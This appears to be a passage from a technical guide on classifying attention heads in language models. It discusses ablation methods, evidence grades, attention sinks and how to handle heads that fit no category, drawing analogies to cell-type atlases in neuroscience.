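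The two definitions use different kinds of evidence. Yin and Steinhardt identified induction heads by their attention on repeated random tokens. To score a function-vector head, they averaged its output over prompts with correct examples. They then inserted that average when the model ran on prompts with shuffled example answers, and measured how much more likely the right answer became. They took the top 2% of heads on each score in each of 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, which ranged from 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

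The groups of induction heads and function-vector heads had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the other five. But in most models, function-vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads ranked similarly high on the function-vector score. Ablating one group could therefore also remove heads that perform the other group's function.

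Yin and Steinhardt first ablated each group of heads without correcting for overlap between the groups. Removing induction heads reduced accuracy on tasks with ten worked examples more than removing random heads did, as earlier studies had found. Yin and Steinhardt then repeated the ablations but spared any head in the other group's top 2%.

| Heads ablated | Accuracy with ten worked examples | Advantage of later tokens over earlier ones |
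|---|---|---|
| Induction heads only | In models above 1 billion parameters, falls about as much as with random heads | In models above 345 million parameters, changes more than with function-vector heads |
| Function-vector heads only | Falls substantially, and by more relative to induction heads as models grow | Changes less |

The last column shows how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, which is the measure Olsson and colleagues used. Induction heads matter more for this than function-vector heads do, though the gap shrinks in larger models. A category's record should therefore include the measure used, because "ablation harms in-context learning" is true of induction heads on this measure and mostly false on the other. Sabry and Belz chose heads by their copying score alone, so some of the harm they found may have come from heads that also carry function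 vectors.

The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads because they were defined by an intervention on worked-example tasks, so it is less surprising that another intervention on such tasks shows they matter. Yin and Steinhardt reduced this problem by scoring heads on 26 tasks and measuring accuracy on 19 others, but both steps still relied on interventions on worked-example tasks. Under the 2% cutoff, some heads in Pythia-70M and Llama 2 also count as function-vector heads, even though the scores in those models were very low.

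Yin and Steinhardt also followed seven Pythia models through eight stages of training. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the function-vector heads had earlier scored as high on induction as ordinary induction heads, but their induction scores fell as their function-vector scores rose. No head changed from a function-vector head into an induction head.

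Yin and Steinhardt prefer the explanation that induction is a stepping stone, which a head abandons once it has learned something more useful. This doesn't account for function-vector heads that never scored high on induction. Alternatively, the heads may do both jobs, with the induction score falling only because their attention has become more varied. Yin and Steinhardt object that ablating function-vector heads with low induction scores still does substantial harm. This shows that a head can perform the function without also doing induction, but not whether the heads that changed still do induction. Ablating those heads late in training and measuring performance on repeated text would test this directly. Until that is done, a head's label should include the stage of training and allow for both jobs.

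### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues traced the circuit GPT-2 small uses to complete the "John and Mary" sentence. The circuit contains 26 heads in seven groups, including three name movers (two in layer 9 and one in layer 10).

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" fell by only 5%, because other heads had begun to copy the name. The researchers labelled the eight with the largest effect "backup name movers", then looked at what these heads do in the intact model. Four closely resembled name movers, two copied both names equally, one favoured the first "John", and one seemed to follow the subjects of clauses. No test on the intact model would have grouped these eight together. "Backup" is therefore better recorded as a role a head takes on after a specific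 ablation than as a type.

Another intervention showed that the circuit's induction heads pass on where the first "John" was in this task, whereas the standard account of induction heads has them copying a token. Their attention pattern alone could not have revealed this. Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of these heads and the duplicate-token heads with outputs from other sentences. The model's preference for "Mary" fell sharply when the repeated name was in a different position in the other sentence, but hardly changed when the names were different and the position was the same.

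The circuit is still a common test case, for example in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), but it is incomplete. Its 26 heads alone achieve 87% of the full model's preference for the right name. Wang and colleagues also removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, expecting both to respond alike. They found similar responses for random sets of heads and for whole groups. But when they searched for the sets that made the responses differ most, the gap was as large as 87% of the original preference. Ablating one whole category at a time can therefore miss interactions between categories.

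### One head with several names

Head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small lowers the probability of "Mary", so Wang and colleagues called it a "negative name mover". Olsson and colleagues had described "anti-copying" heads, which make the continuation of a repeated sequence less likely. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) showed that both descriptions fit this head because it suppresses copying in general. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict a second "love". The head attends to the first one and suppresses the repeat, which leaves more probability for "war".

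McDougall and colleagues sampled from the 5% of predictions in ordinary web text that the head affected most, and 80% of the sampled cases were copy suppression. The head's weights are also consistent with copy suppression. For about 85% of the tokens in the vocabulary, attending to a token makes it one of the ten that the head suppresses most. For about 96%, predicting the token makes the head attend most strongly to that same token.

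They then reversed the usual ablation by removing everything the head does except copy suppression:

share explained = 1 − (change in predictions with only copy suppression left) / (change with the head's direct effect removed)

Keeping only what the description covers preserved 76.9% of the head's effect. This is much stronger support for a label than showing that the head matters, because a wrong description would have preserved little of the effect. About a quarter of the effect still needs another explanation.

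This finding lets us merge two candidate categories and replace a name that came from one task. In GPT-2 Medium, the two heads that stood out most in the attention part of the weight test were among the three that most opposed the right answer in the "John and Mary" task. McDougall and colleagues also found weaker cases in Pythia. Tigges and colleagues found that copy suppression in Pythia mostly affects the wrong name, so a label such as "harms the correct answer" would not have transferred.

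### How ablation can mislead

Copy suppression also partly explains why removing the name movers did so little harm. Once the name movers stop predicting "Mary", the suppressing heads have nothing to suppress. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the recovery to two such heads, so the backup heads were not solely responsible.

Neurons can compensate in the same way. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) describes a component that raises a token's score and a later one that partly cancels the increase. If the first adds 10 and the second subtracts 7 in response, ablating the first lowers the score by only 3. Researchers should also measure a component's direct effect while holding later components fixed. If the direct effect is large and the total effect is small, they should look for components whose contributions change after the ablation.

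The effects of ablating several heads also don't simply add up. Olsson and colleagues suggest that a later layer may rely on two heads but work reasonably well with either one. They also found that removing most heads other than induction heads seemed to increase in-context learning, probably because the damage made ordinary prediction worse, so context could help with more tokens. A measure based on a difference can improve because the model has become worse overall.

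The replacement for a head's output matters too:

| Replacement | What it removes | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | The whole output | Later layers may rely on the head's usual average |
| Average over reference texts | Whatever varies between those texts | Keeps whatever the texts have in common |
| Output from another text | Information specific to the original text | Adds misleading information from the other text |
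| Even attention to all earlier tokens | The head's choice of where to attend | The head still copies, and may write more than usual |

Wang and colleagues found that replacing a head's output with zeros gave noisy results, so they used its average output over a set of reference sentences. These had the same grammar as the original sentences but three unrelated names. An average over the original sentences would still have carried the information that a name was repeated, because every sentence repeated one. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) instead spreads the head's attention evenly over the text. This is gentler than deleting the output, but a head that normally attends to the first token and copies almost nothing would then write a mixture of the whole text. Researchers should try at least two replacements. Yin and Steinhardt's main result held with averages, zeros and the outputs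 of other heads.

### When the layout of the prompt changes the heads

Li and colleagues tested whether the same heads matter when a prompt presents the same evidence in a different order. They gave Pythia-410M prompts with 200 symbols, each B or C, followed by 50 copies of A. They measured how much the model's preference between two answer words, "various" and "successful", changed when the number of Bs rose from 50 to 150. Neither word was correct. They then searched for a small set of heads, up to 12, that scored well on two measures:

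removal = 1 − |effect after ablation| / |original effect|

recovery = 1 − |original effect − change after swapping| / |original effect|

Swapping here means replacing the heads' outputs with their averages from prompts with the other count. If the original effect is 2, an ablation that leaves 0.3 gives a removal score of 0.85, and a swap that changes the preference by 1.6 gives a recovery score of 0.8. The recovery score is negative if the swap shifts the preference in the wrong direction or overshoots by a large amount. Using both scores helps distinguish heads that carry the information from heads whose removal merely disrupts the model.

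| Order of symbols | Heads selected | Effect removed | Removed by random heads from the same layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Bs first | 1 | 91% | 2% |
| All Cs first | 12 | 66% | 4% |
| Alternating | 3 | 92% | 6% |
| Random | About 7 | 87% | 7% |

Each set easily beats its control, so a researcher who used only one layout would have trusted the result. But the single head selected with the Bs first isn't among the 12 selected with the Cs first. Those 12 still gave a recovery score of 0.96 with the Bs first, so more than one set of heads can pass the same test. When Li and colleagues chose eight heads for each layout and tried them in the others, recovery ranged from −0.84 to 0.89.

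The study uses the same trained network for all five seeds, rather than training a new one for each. The seed changes the prompts only when the symbols are in random order. In the other three layouts the prompts are identical every time, so selecting the same heads again isn't evidence of stability. For the random order, Li and colleagues list the heads for three seeds, and the two least similar lists share five of nine heads. They found similar effects in other models, but note that this doesn't show that the models use corresponding heads.

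Some heads chosen on symbolic tasks did affect answers in ordinary language. Li and colleagues chose eight heads using only symbols and yes/no answers, then ablated them on questions about which of two claims had more supporting reports. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads and 15.2 for heads chosen on the ordinary-language questions. The eight heads may process the evidence, or they may only help to write "yes" and "no". To distinguish these explanations, researchers should keep a category's members fixed while changing the layout, the wording and the answer words.

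### Grades of evidence

The sheet below turns these tests into three grades. The numbers of runs are conventions, and researchers can make them stricter.

| Evidence | Candidate | Supported | Established |
|---|---|---|---|
| A written test or a cluster picks out the members | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Independent training runs containing the category | 1 | 2 or more | 5 or more, from at least two model families |
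| Correct predictions on new text, using a measurement that didn't define the category | Not needed | Yes | Yes |
| More of the predicted harm than from matched random sets | Not needed | In one network | In several networks from two families, sparing heads that belong to overlapping categories |

Recurrence and ablation have separate rows because a component's stability across runs is weak evidence of its importance. A successful swap between networks strengthens any grade, but the sheet doesn't require one, since such swaps are often impractical.

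Each grade should apply to a specific claim, because the same heads can earn different grades for different claims:

| Claim | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads help models use earlier text to predict later tokens | Established | The heads recur widely, and ablation has the predicted effect in larger models from several families |
| Induction heads drive learning from worked examples in models above 1 billion parameters | Failed | Ablation does about as much harm as removing random heads |
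| Function-vector heads drive learning from worked examples | Supported | Ablation does the predicted harm in several families, but a similar intervention defined the heads |
| Copy-suppression heads stop models from repeating words | Supported | The evidence is detailed for GPT-2 small and thinner for other models |
| Backup name movers form a type | Candidate | The evidence comes from one task in one network, and the heads normally behave differently |

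A grade can also go down. If a category fails a properly controlled ablation in a new model, researchers should first check for compensation and try another replacement method. If it still fails, they should restrict the claim to the models where it held and record the failure in the category's next version.

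## Handling components that fit no category

Heads that pass none of the diagnostic tests stay unassigned, but for very different reasons. Some did nothing on the chosen text and need to be tested on more text, while others fall between two categories and may already be well understood.

| Reason | Test | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| It does nothing on the chosen text | Its output is tiny compared with the rest of its layer, and ablating it hardly changes the loss | Dormant on the text tested |
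| It lies between two categories | Repeated classification alternates between the same two, and its attention patterns form one cloud | The broader category and a position |
| It does several jobs | Its attention patterns form separate clumps, and each clump passes a different test | Several labels |
| It appears in one run only | No head in any layer of the other replicates resembles it | Unassigned, with the number of runs searched |
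| Its category is rare | A few unassigned heads in other replicates resemble it | A provisional category |
| It was measured badly | Its scores change a lot with a new sample of the same kind of text | Unassigned until someone measures it again |

Researchers should check for bad measurement first, because unreliable scores can imitate any of the other reasons.

Rare categories are easy to miss because one head can't form a cluster. If a category has one head per network, pooling the unassigned heads of 50 replicates could provide 50 examples. Tasic and colleagues had a similar problem with rare cells, so they added cells from mice bred to label chosen kinds of neuron. They warn that the proportions of cell types in their data therefore don't match those in the brain. Choosing text to activate rare heads would likewise distort estimates of how often heads are active.

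### Core and intermediate members

After defining their 133 clusters, Tasic and colleagues tested how firmly each cell belonged to its cluster. They divided the cells into five random groups, calculated each cluster's centre from four of them, and assigned every cell in the fifth to the cluster with the most similar centre. They did this with each group held out in turn, and repeated the whole procedure 100 times. They called cells "core" if they were assigned to their original cluster more than 90 times, and "intermediate" otherwise.

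Of the cells, 21,195 were core and 2,627 (11%) were intermediate. About 95% of the intermediate cells alternated between just two clusters, so most had a definite position between two neighbouring clusters.

The team drew the result as a "constellation diagram". Each cluster is a disc whose area shows its number of core cells, and the thickness of a line between two discs shows how many intermediate cells connect them. The diagram can show relationships that a tree can't. For example, it links a type in the deepest layer of the visual cortex to a type in another subclass, although the two are on separate branches of the tree.

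The same procedure works for heads, with a new sample of text in each round. If a head returns to the induction category 64 times and lands among the duplicate-token heads 36 times, it is an intermediate member and adds to the line between the two categories. A head that scatters over five categories isn't between any of them and should stay unassigned. Small categories need care, because leaving out one of three members can move the centre considerably. Tasic and colleagues first used random forests for this step, but switched to comparing centres because the forests penalised small clusters.

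A head's position between two categories can also be a number. If x is the list of the head's measurements, and a and b are the centres of the categories, then

t = (x − a) · (b − a) / |b − a|²

d = |x − a − t(b − a)|

The position t is 0 at the first centre, 1 at the second and 0.5 halfway between them. The distance d is measured from the head to the line joining the centres. If d is larger than it is for nearly all core members, the head isn't between the two categories, whatever its value of t.

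If only a few heads are intermediate, researchers should keep both categories and list those heads as links. If many heads reliably fill the space between the centres, a single broader category with a value of t for each head is more accurate. Finding few intermediate heads doesn't prove a gap exists, because only heads very close to a boundary switch sides.

### When a classifier should abstain

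Tasic and colleagues also had a rule for placing cells from another study in their taxonomy. They classified each cell 100 times, using different subsets of the marker genes. If a cell landed in one cluster less than 80% of the time, they moved it up the tree until the clusters below that point had a combined share above 80%. Under this rule, a head that lands among token-copying induction heads 55 times and word-copying ones 40 times would be labelled an induction head, with 95% confidence.

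Incomplete reference data is another reason to abstain, besides low confidence. *Uncertainty-aware single-cell annotation with a hierarchical reject option* lists it among the causes of uncertainty, and *A comparison of automatic cell identification methods for single-cell RNA sequencing data* recommends a classifier that can reject a cell. But having that option doesn't ensure that a classifier uses it correctly. *Evaluation of single-cell classifiers for single-cell RNA sequencing data sets* tested tools on a cell line that was missing from their reference data, and the tools with an "unassigned" label applied it to only a small part of that cell line. The same tools left most T cells of similar subtypes unassigned, although the broader label "T cell" would have been correct.

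A likely reason is that a classifier's confidence measures only how well each available category fits relative to the others. Suppose two categories are equally common, and each follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. A head that is 10 units from one centre and 11 from the other almost certainly belongs to neither, but the classifier's odds in favour of the nearer category are still e^((11² − 10²)/2), or about 36,000 to 1.

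If a head is close to several related categories, researchers should label it with their shared parent category. If it is farther from every category's centre than nearly all of that category's core members are, they should leave it unassigned, regardless of the classifier's confidence.

### Heads that rest on the first token

Many heads give most of their attention to the first token, the usual attention sink. They could form a category of their own, be in a temporary state, or have no function.

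The best evidence for a temporary state comes from heads that are active only on some inputs. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai and colleagues, 2024) reports that one head in Llama 2-7B (layer 16, head 25) attends mainly to the first token on Wikipedia articles but not on code. Setting the head's output to zero clearly increased the model's loss on code but had little effect on Wikipedia, so a researcher who tested only prose would have thought the head useless.

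A head can also be active at one token and nearly inactive at the next. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe and otherwise to the first token. The vector it copies from the first token is very small, so the head adds almost nothing when it attends there. In Mistral-7B, *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* counted a head as abstaining when at least 90% of its attention fell on sinks. The median head abstained at 3.8% of tokens, but a quarter of heads abstained at more than 22.6%.

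Biologists also have to separate types from states. Tasic and colleagues compared their cells with cells from mice that had been raised in the dark, including some mice that were later exposed to light. Several of the types they had identified had unusually high or low activity in genes that respond to light, so they concluded that some types were probably states.

There is some evidence that some heads may have no function. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, removed heads one at a time from three models. Removing those with the highest sink scores, meaning those that attended most to the first token, hardly changed accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. But when they used this score to prune 25% of Llama-3.1-8B, average accuracy on multiple-choice tests fell from 67.3% to 63.1%, and perplexity on ordinary text rose from 7.71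 to 20.55. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the loss rose by ln(20.55/7.71), or 0.98. Parts of a model that seem redundant on exam questions can matter a lot for predicting text. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) found that removing heads with similarly high sink scores could either improve or harm performance.

A head's output is a better guide to whether it is inactive than its attention to the first token. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 12 scores for finding inactive heads in 14 models. For each input, they set to zero the outputs of all heads that a score marked as inactive. With attention to the first token as the score, they could remove an average of 4.6% of heads and keep MMLU accuracy within 1% of the original. With the best of the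 other 11 scores for each model, they could remove 12.2%. Picking the best score for each model favours the alternatives, but one of them, the size of a head's output relative to its layer's average, was among the best three scores in 13 of the 14 models.

The cutoff for relative output size also varied less across datasets than the cutoff for first-token attention. To mark 15% of the heads in one model as inactive, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues needed a cutoff for relative output size of 0.457 on MMLU and 0.435 on PIQA, another set of questions. The cutoff for first-token attention was 0.077 on MMLU and 0.265 on PIQA.

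The BLOOM models come closest to having a distinct category of inactive heads. *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers* (Schallon, 2026) reports that 31% to 44% of the heads in these models attend mostly to the first token. In every BLOOM model, most heads give that token either near-zero attention or more than 0.8, with few in between, and the result is stable across prompts.

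Schallon attributes this to BLOOM's way of encoding position, which penalises attention to distant tokens by a different amount for each head:

penalty per token of distance = 2^(−8(h + 1)/H)

Here h is the head's number, counting from zero, and H is the number of heads in the layer. The affected heads mostly have high numbers, so the formula gives them the gentlest penalties, not the steepest as Schallon says. With 16 heads, the penalty at a distance of 100 tokens is about 71 for head 0 and 0.39 for head 15. A simpler explanation is that only heads with gentle penalties can attend to the first token from far away.

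These heads can learn to do something else. Schallon replaced their query, key and value weights with random ones and retrained them, which raised the number of healthy heads in one model from 242 to 379 out of 384. Training without new random weights made none of the unhealthy heads healthy. The retrained models were better at predicting text like their training data but worse on a varied set of prompts, so it isn't clear that the original model was missing anything useful.

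Heads that attend to a sink may do so through different mechanisms. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced the sink in GPT-2 small to an interaction between a constant added to each query, the first feed-forward layer's processing of position, and the key weights. Setting the constant to zero cut average attention to the first token from 0.56 to 0.25. Erasing the identity of the first token had almost no effect. Other models lack one or more of those three parts and still have sinks.

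Heads that attend to sinks don't all have the same effect. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, found two kinds of sink in image models. Some have a value vector less than a fifth of the usual size, so heads that attend to them add almost nothing. Others have a vector of normal size, which the head adds to many positions. Zeroing the vector changed the model's representations for the second kind but not the first. In a language model that reads from left to right, the first position can't contain information about later text, so a head that attends to it could add little more than a constant to other positions. Sinks at later positions could carry more information. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) found such sinks in the middle layers of some large models.

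The pattern may be common because heads have few other ways to switch off. *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a head can switch off completely for some tokens only by attending fully to the first token. Heads attend to the first token less when they have another way to switch off, such as a gate on their output. In an experiment described in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, adding this gate to each head cut attention to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. Few heads in such a model would fit a category defined by attention to the first token, even if they were idle just as often.

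It is therefore best to record resting as a state. A category for resting heads would also be too broad to be useful, since Barbero and colleagues found strong sinks in about 80% of the heads in Llama 3.1 405B. For each kind of text, researchers should record how often a head's output is small relative to its layer. They should call a head "dormant on the text tested" only if its output is almost always small and ablation confirms that it has little effect. They also need to test enough text. If a head is active in 1% of documents, there is a 37% chance that a sample of 100 documents will include none of them, and a 5% chance with a sample of 300.

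### Three policies in one census

Suppose 88 heads in a 144-head model clearly meet the criteria for a category. Researchers diagnose the other 56 (all the numbers in this example are invented):

| Diagnosis | Heads |
|---|---|
| Between two categories | 14 |
| Dormant on all the text tested | 12 |
| Several jobs, which the average scores had hidden | 8 |
| Attend from closing to opening brackets, for which there is no category | 6 |
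| Unreliable scores | 5 |
| No explanation | 11 |

They report coverage in two ways. Coverage by heads is the share of heads with a label. Coverage by loss measures how much of the heads' joint effect on prediction remains without the unlabelled ones:

coverage by loss = 1 − (loss without unlabelled heads − normal loss) / (loss without any heads − normal loss)

"Without" means replacing a head's output with its average. The normal loss is 3.20, and the loss without any heads is 5.20.

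| Policy | Heads labelled | Coverage by heads | Loss without unlabelled heads | Coverage by loss | Labels that later fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force every head into the nearest category | 144 | 100% | 3.20 | 100% | 34 |
| Leave all 56 unassigned | 88 | 61% | 3.80 | 70% | 0 |
| Open a provisional category for every unexplained group | 105 | 73% | 3.56 | 82% | 11 |
| Choose according to the diagnosis | 116 | 81% | 3.42 | 89% | 0 |

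Forcing every head into a category gives perfect coverage, but almost a quarter of the labels are wrong. It also distorts the count of each type. The 12 dormant heads attend mainly to the first token, as induction heads do when idle, so they might all be labeled as induction heads. That would raise the number labeled as induction heads from 10 to 22, or from 7% of the model's heads to 15%.

Leaving every difficult head unassigned avoids false labels, but it discards what the researchers know about the 22 heads that lie between categories or do several jobs. It also hides the bracket heads among the other unassigned heads.

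Under the provisional policy, the researchers cluster the 6 bracket heads and the 11 unexplained heads into four groups and name each group. Only the bracket group recurs in other training runs, so they have to withdraw the other three names.

Combining the policies is better. The 8 heads with several jobs get several labels, the 14 intermediate heads get a broader label and a position, and the bracket heads get a provisional category. The other 28 stay unassigned. The researchers should report these groups separately, because a broad or provisional label is less informative than a full one.

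Coverage by loss also helps researchers decide what to study next. If two of the unexplained heads account for half of the remaining increase of 0.22, the researchers should study those two before the 12 dormant heads. Because heads compensate for one another, the researchers should also ablate the labelled heads alone. If that raises the loss to 5.08, the labelled heads account for 94% of the total effect by this measure, and the researchers should report coverage as 89% to 94%.

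### What published coverage figures leave out

Coverage figures depend heavily on the unit counted and on how broad the categories are. In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, twelve named operations cover 82.7% of the attention in Mistral-7B that doesn't go to sinks. But in 1,005 of the 1,024 heads, no single operation dominates. The operations also include categories as broad as attending to any token 17 to 64 positions back. The remaining 17.3% is attention to function words at least 65 tokens back, and adding this as a thirteenth operation would bring coverage to 100% without explaining anything more.

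Average coverage can also hide differences between layers. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) used GPT-4o to look for patterns in the tokens that each head's weights promote. GPT-4o described a pattern for 60% to 96% of heads per layer in the middle and upper layers of two models, but for only 20% to 60% in the early and last layers. Human reviewers agreed with GPT-4o 80% of the time about whether a pattern was present, so a coverage figure should come with an error rate.

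Even a labelled head may be only partly explained. Kissane and colleagues warn that the ten features they examined per head are too few to capture the head's whole role. Coverage by loss can hide this problem, because it counts a labelled head's full effect even if the label describes only one of the head's functions.

### When leftovers justify a new category

Researchers can open a provisional category when several unassigned heads resemble one another, their scores are reliable, and a written test picks them out on new text. These conditions correspond to the "candidate" grade of evidence. In Miller and colleagues' naming scheme, the category would have an identifier and a preferred name, but no aligned name yet.

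The next step is to look for the category among the unclassified components of other training runs. *Cluster replicability in single-cell and single-nucleus atlases of the mouse brain* similarly compared two large atlases, looking for pairs of clusters that were each other's best match. The matched clusters were in consistent places in the brain and also appeared in independent datasets. Matches between heads need to be compared with a null baseline.

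A provisional category should become permanent once it reaches the "supported" grade, but it should also have a deadline. If a category appears in half of all training runs, the chance that it will be absent from five new runs is only 3%. If it appears in none of the five, researchers can withdraw the name and return the heads to the unassigned group, with a note of what they tried.

Leftover components can be important even when they don't divide into clear types. An atlas of the adult human brain contains a mixed group called "splatter neurons". *Schizophrenia-associated changes in neuronal subpopulations in the human midbrain* found the same kind of cells repeatedly, and poor data quality did not explain them. They varied more than any other neurons in the samples, but they showed more changes associated with schizophrenia than the main populations did. Researchers who discarded them as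 unclassifiable would have missed most of those changes.

For the same reason, a census should include its unassigned heads, with each head's raw scores, its effect on the loss and the reason it was left unassigned. Others can then test these heads on new text or match them with unassigned heads from their own models. Publishing a large unassigned share also removes the temptation to loosen definitions until everything fits. For neurons, the share will probably be very large, because only about 1% to 4% of neurons in the GPT-2 and Pythia models had close counterparts in every other training run.
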